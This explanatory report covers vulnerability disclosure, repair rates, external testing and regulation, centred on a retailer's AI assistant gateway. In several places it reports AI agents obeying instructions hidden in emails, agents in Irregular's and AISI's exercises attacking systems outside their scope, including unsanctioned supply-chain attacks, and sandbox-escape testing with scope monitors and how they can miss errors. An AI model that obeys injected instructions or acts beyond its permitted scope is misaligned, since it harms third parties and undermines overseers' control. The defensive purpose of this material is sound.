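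The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to take security measures. According to its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, some people in her position search for the personal contact details of security staff, and others decide that reporting isn't worth the effort. If they report a problem and hear nothing, they may publish it to force a repair. The directive therefore requires agencies to list an address for security reports for every .gov domain and to have the reports read by people who can judge them. Without such an address, the retailer's gap may stay open even after somebody has found it.

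The report then needs an owner with the authority to change the setting. One team at the retailer runs the gateway and another wrote the upload route, so each could reasonably think the missing filter is the other's responsibility. Without an owner, the report can go back and forth between teams for weeks. CISA has agencies record which unit is responsible for the services on each domain.

The owner also needs a deadline, or the repair will lose out to work that has one. In *SoK*, a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report that finders commonly give software makers 90 days to release a fix before publishing the details. That is far too long for one missing line in a configuration file. But CISA's *Improving Vulnerability Disclosure Together (Officially)* (2020) warns that deadlines can cause rushed fixes, so its target times are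 for measuring performance and are not compulsory. The retailer could allow one hour to switch off uploads and two days to attach the filter and test it properly.

Waiting is risky because other people can find the same gap. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held software flaws each year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. A gap that anyone can find by uploading a PDF is probably easier to rediscover than most software flaws.

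After the repair, the finder should repeat the original test. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to fully remove the flaw. The retailer's engineer might test the repair with a PDF of typed text and see the block message, while the customer's scanned PDF still gets an answer. CISA requires agencies to tell the finder the outcome, which gives the finder a chance to object, but it doesn't require a retest. If the finder has lost interest, somebody who didn't make the repair should repeat the test.

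Developers who forgot one line may have forgotten others, so the retailer should look for the same gap on every route and every gateway. If it doesn't, an attacker who hears about the first gap can try the same request elsewhere. The retailer also has to find out whether anyone used the gap. CISA requires agencies to assess past harm from a reported problem and, where appropriate, treat it as a breach. For the retailer, that assessment means checking every upload since the route went live.

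Finally, the retailer turns the customer's PDF into a permanent synthetic check. Without it, the next developer who adds a route can bring the gap back. The retailer should also use the report to improve its other controls. Reviewers can ask which filter covers each new route, and the security team can count the messages the filter examines. The retailer should record that an outsider found this gap, because such records are its best evidence of what review and monitoring both miss.

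### How often owners repair what outsiders report

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on a real misconfiguration. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found that 12.7% used Google Analytics without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses, an omission that a German court had ruled unlawful. In an experiment on 4,754 of these sites, they wrote to most of the owners, sent a reminder after a month if the problem remained, and did not contact a control group. Of the owners they notified, 56.6% made the repair, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

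The wording and the sender made a large difference. Emails from computer scientists warning about privacy led to repairs in 33.9% of cases, compared with 76.3% for letters from a university law group about legal compliance. By mistake, all of the law group's reminder letters mentioned fines, so the effect of the sender is hard to separate from the effect of the threat.

A letter about an open model server might not do as well. Maass and colleagues chose a setting that was easy to change and that owners had no reason to keep. German law also requires almost all website owners to publish their contact details. Even so, collecting addresses by hand took an average of 75 seconds per site, or about 166 hours for the 7,979 sites on the original list. In earlier studies that relied on registration records and standard addresses, sometimes more than half of the emails bounced. In a follow-up survey,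 19.5% of owners said they hadn't known their site was running Google Analytics, so they could not have reviewed the setting.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) also found that notifying website operators had a large effect. Without a message, only 4.3% of them fixed all their problems within a month. Describing how an attacker could exploit the problem didn't seem to help. The repair rate was 45.3% when the message included a description and 52.0% when it didn't, though the samples for some types of problem were small.

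Someone who finds a misconfiguration but can't identify the owner can report it through an intermediary. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) describes a campaign to fix a setting that lets strangers change a domain's records. The second round of notices went to 168 national computer security teams, with a link to a page where each team could compare its progress with the others'. After three rounds, owners had fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains but only 53.59% of the vulnerable nameservers, the machines that hold the records. Some owners would probably have made the repair without the campaign. Web hosting companies are less reliable intermediaries. *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that many don't closely monitor abuse or make customers fix problems.

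The little evidence on AI products is less encouraging. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes reports to 67 vendors about AI email agents that obeyed instructions hidden in messages. All four makers of agent frameworks acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 makers of finished apps did, and the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out. These flaws are harder to fix than a wrong setting, so owners of exposed AI servers may well do better.

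The repair rate also seems to depend on how many reports an owner receives. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report code flaws to outside maintainers. Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws when finders sent a few carefully chosen reports, but only 5% to 26% when finders sent them in bulk. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed the flaws in 5% of 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent directly, compared with 25% of 1,871 that a firm had reviewed first. The programmes differed in the age and severity of the flaws, and in how many reports were correct, so the comparison doesn't prove that sending fewer reports would get more of them fixed.

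### Ways to get tested from outside

A company can wait for reports like the customer's or arrange for outsiders to test its systems. Volunteers cost the least, but they choose what to look at and can usually see only what any stranger can. They also take a legal risk, since many countries make it a crime to access a computer without permission. CISA requires agencies to publish a disclosure policy that authorises good-faith testing and promises not to pursue legal action over it. The policy must allow anonymous reports and eventually cover every system reachable from the internet, including those exposed by accident, such as a forgotten demo chatbot. A private company can make the same promise, but only for its own systems, not its suppliers'.

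A bug bounty adds payment for valid reports. CISA notes that this may attract people who wouldn't otherwise look, but also more low-quality reports. Because the company pays people to find flaws, it can easily learn of more than it can fix.

Hired testers can examine settings that strangers can't reach. With a login to the retailer's cloud account, they could discover that the assistant's database account can issue refunds. But they test for a fixed period, and they usually start from the owner's list of systems, so they may miss the same things the security review missed. The retailer could ask them to spend the first day building their own list.

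Government institutes can get even deeper access. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* attributes findings such as those on ChatGPT Agent to access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Such partnerships are voluntary and serve a few leading developers, so a retailer is unlikely to get one.

AI agents can probe systems continuously for less money than hired testers. The main danger is that an agent will attack a system its operator had no permission to test, as in Irregular's exercises. Newer models are not necessarily safer. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through software it depends on.

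| Form of testing | What the tester can see | Cost to the owner | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer disclosure | What any stranger can reach | Staff time to answer reports | No policy permits the test |
| Bug bounty | Mostly the same, on systems the owner lists | Rewards and staff time | The finder goes beyond the listed systems |
| Hired testers | Anything in the contract, including internal accounts | A fee for each test | The contract omits a supplier whose systems they touch |
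| Government institute | Safeguard details and non-public tools | Staff time to support the testers | A tester reveals confidential information |
| AI agents | Whatever access the operator gives them | Computing power and human checking | The agent attacks somebody else's system |

A disclosure policy and a few synthetic checks are probably the best start for a company of the retailer's size. Hiring testers becomes worthwhile when the assistant gets a tool that can spend money or change records.

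### Gaps between organisations

Even a clear report can go unanswered if two organisations each think the other should fix the problem. LiteLLM's maker does not treat setup mistakes, such as an unset master key, as vulnerabilities. It is fair to expect operators to fix these mistakes, since they chose the settings and hold the customers' data. But anyone trying to get the problem fixed then has to find and contact hundreds of operators, when the maker could prevent most new cases by changing one default. LiteLLM eventually made that default safer, but its setup guide still used the example key as of September 9, 2026, according to The Hacker News.

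The maker's view of a flaw also affects how urgent it looks to others. Wiz said another LiteLLM flaw lets an intruder run commands with full control of the gateway's container. LiteLLM rated it 2.1 out of 10 because the intruder needs an administrator's account first. But anyone can act as an administrator on a gateway that still accepts the example key. An operator who sorts repairs by the maker's score could leave a serious problem until last.

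When a partner runs the system, the organisation whose model or data is at risk may have no way to check the settings. In Irregular's tests, the labs supplied models without their usual filters and Irregular supplied the environment. Each lab had good reason to verify the isolation, but Irregular was better placed to do it. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with partners on scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test, and how partners notify it of incidents. AISI stopped its own runs on July 28 but told OpenAI about them six days later. A contract should specify who checks the isolation before each run, who can stop the run, and how soon each side must tell the other about a problem.

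### What Anthropic asks of its testing partners

Anthropic published its own set of practices on August 31, 2026. It follows them and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them too. They don't apply to ordinary customers, whose models have filters against cyberattacks.

By default, a cybersecurity evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection allowed is to the model, and partners should keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Partners must verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

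Partners should also have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, ideally at length. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so 100 similar runs would have had less than a 1% chance of producing one.

Every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants partners to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the real systems it meets are simulated. In AISI's test, nobody had told the models how they could and could not use their internet access, which AISI considers a possible cause of the incident.

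While the test runs, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The partner gives the monitor the scope of the exercise, and if the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. This addresses one of the difficulties Irregular had, which was that ordinary security tools flagged legitimate attacks as well as forbidden ones.

These practices link the checks before a test to the monitoring during it, because both use the same written scope. They would probably have prevented most of the known incidents. However, both could miss a mistake in the scope. If a partner lists a real company's domain as a fictional target, the prompt will permit the attack and the monitor will not flag it. The sealed sandbox would then be the only protection. Anthropic also asks partners to commit to the practices but does not describe any inspection to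 confirm that they follow them.

### What official rules require

Some official rules now combine security review with monitoring, although the clearest ones cover US government cloud services, not AI. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires cloud providers to combine assessments, scans, bug bounties, penetration tests and automated tests of controls in one process for finding weaknesses, and encourages them to use their existing security and architecture reviews in that process. An outdated description of a control counts as a vulnerability that the provider has to fix. Under that rule, the retailer would have to correct its false claim that everything passes through the filter, as well as repair the gateway. A failure in the detection process is also a vulnerability, so a synthetic check that has stopped running would count.

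The time limits are less strict. Providers in FedRAMP's Class B "should" look for weaknesses at least monthly in systems that are likely to drift. They should reduce or remove the most harmful weaknesses within four days if an attacker could probably exploit them over the internet. For less urgent ones, they have up to 192 days. Because reducing the harm is enough, a provider could meet the limit by closing a route and repairing the weakness later.

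These rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to wait until June 2027, but brought the date forward after a new CISA directive and called the older process of monthly scans insufficient. Providers that still don't comply by March 7, 2027 will lose their certification.

CISA's directives vary in how well they cover settings, and *BOD 25-01* connects review to monitoring most directly. Before an agency approves a new cloud tenant (its own area on a shared cloud service), it must apply CISA's required settings and begin continuous monitoring. Officials can accept exceptions but must explain them. However, when CISA issued the directive, it had final settings for only one product, Microsoft's Office 365.

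CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directive that prompted FedRAMP's change, has agencies set repair deadlines according to whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. The deadline is 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next planned upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. CISA assesses the last three criteria for every flaw with a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. A company's own misconfiguration usually has no CVE number, so an agency might have three days to fix a code flaw but no deadline for securing an open database.

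NIST's guidance for AI is at an earlier stage. In its older manual, Johnson and colleagues already ask staff to compare live settings with an approved baseline, which suits an AI gateway as well as any other server. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It found that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms for monitoring AI systems after release were still immature, and it lists who should do the monitoring among the open questions. The report notes that findings from monitoring can improve testing before release, but it describes problems and sets no requirements. NIST's planned security controls for AI, which would cover assistants and agents, are still unfinished.

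In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to make them suitably secure. Providers must also collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, and use it to update their risk assessments. In principle, this links monitoring to review. But the EU has postponed these duties through an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for the Annex III uses was August 2, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the new law also revises the monitoring requirements. Enforcement of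 the separate rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The retailer's assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so the security and monitoring duties would not apply to it even after 2027.

### The case against more process

The retailer might have six developers and no security staff. If it requires a board meeting and a signed form for every route, the developers may wait longer for approval than they spend writing the code, and somebody will eventually put a route live without asking. A heavy process can therefore create the unlisted systems it was supposed to prevent. But a small team can do the most useful parts of the process without hiring anyone. It can publish a security address, choose who reads it and turn each valid report into a test.

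Reports can also arrive faster than anyone can act on them, so more outside testing makes sense only while a company can keep up with the results. Suppose AI agents send a company 100 reports a week, and each takes half an hour to check. Checking them all takes 50 hours, more than a full-time job, before anybody repairs anything. If 20 of the reports are real and the team can fix eight a week, it will have 120 known gaps after ten weeks. These numbers are invented, but the number of published software flaws did rise from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same period of 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. They advise finders to send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, and funders to pay for reviews and repairs more than for further findings. Their study leaves out network configuration, but the advice seems at least as good for settings, where the proposed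 fix may be a single line.

The hardest objection to answer is that rules can lead companies to produce evidence instead of testing. A weekly scan that omits the trade-fair chatbot still generates a tidy record. CISA has agencies report how many valid problems are open and how old they are, which is useful, but staff under pressure could improve both figures by rejecting more reports as invalid. FedRAMP is aware of this danger and strongly discourages separate processes run by compliance departments, unless they take their data directly from the teams that maintain the service. It also requires regular assessments of whether each provider's validation programme is effective and complete. An assessor could test this by planting a harmless gap, such as an empty server that accepts any password, and seeing whether anyone finds it.
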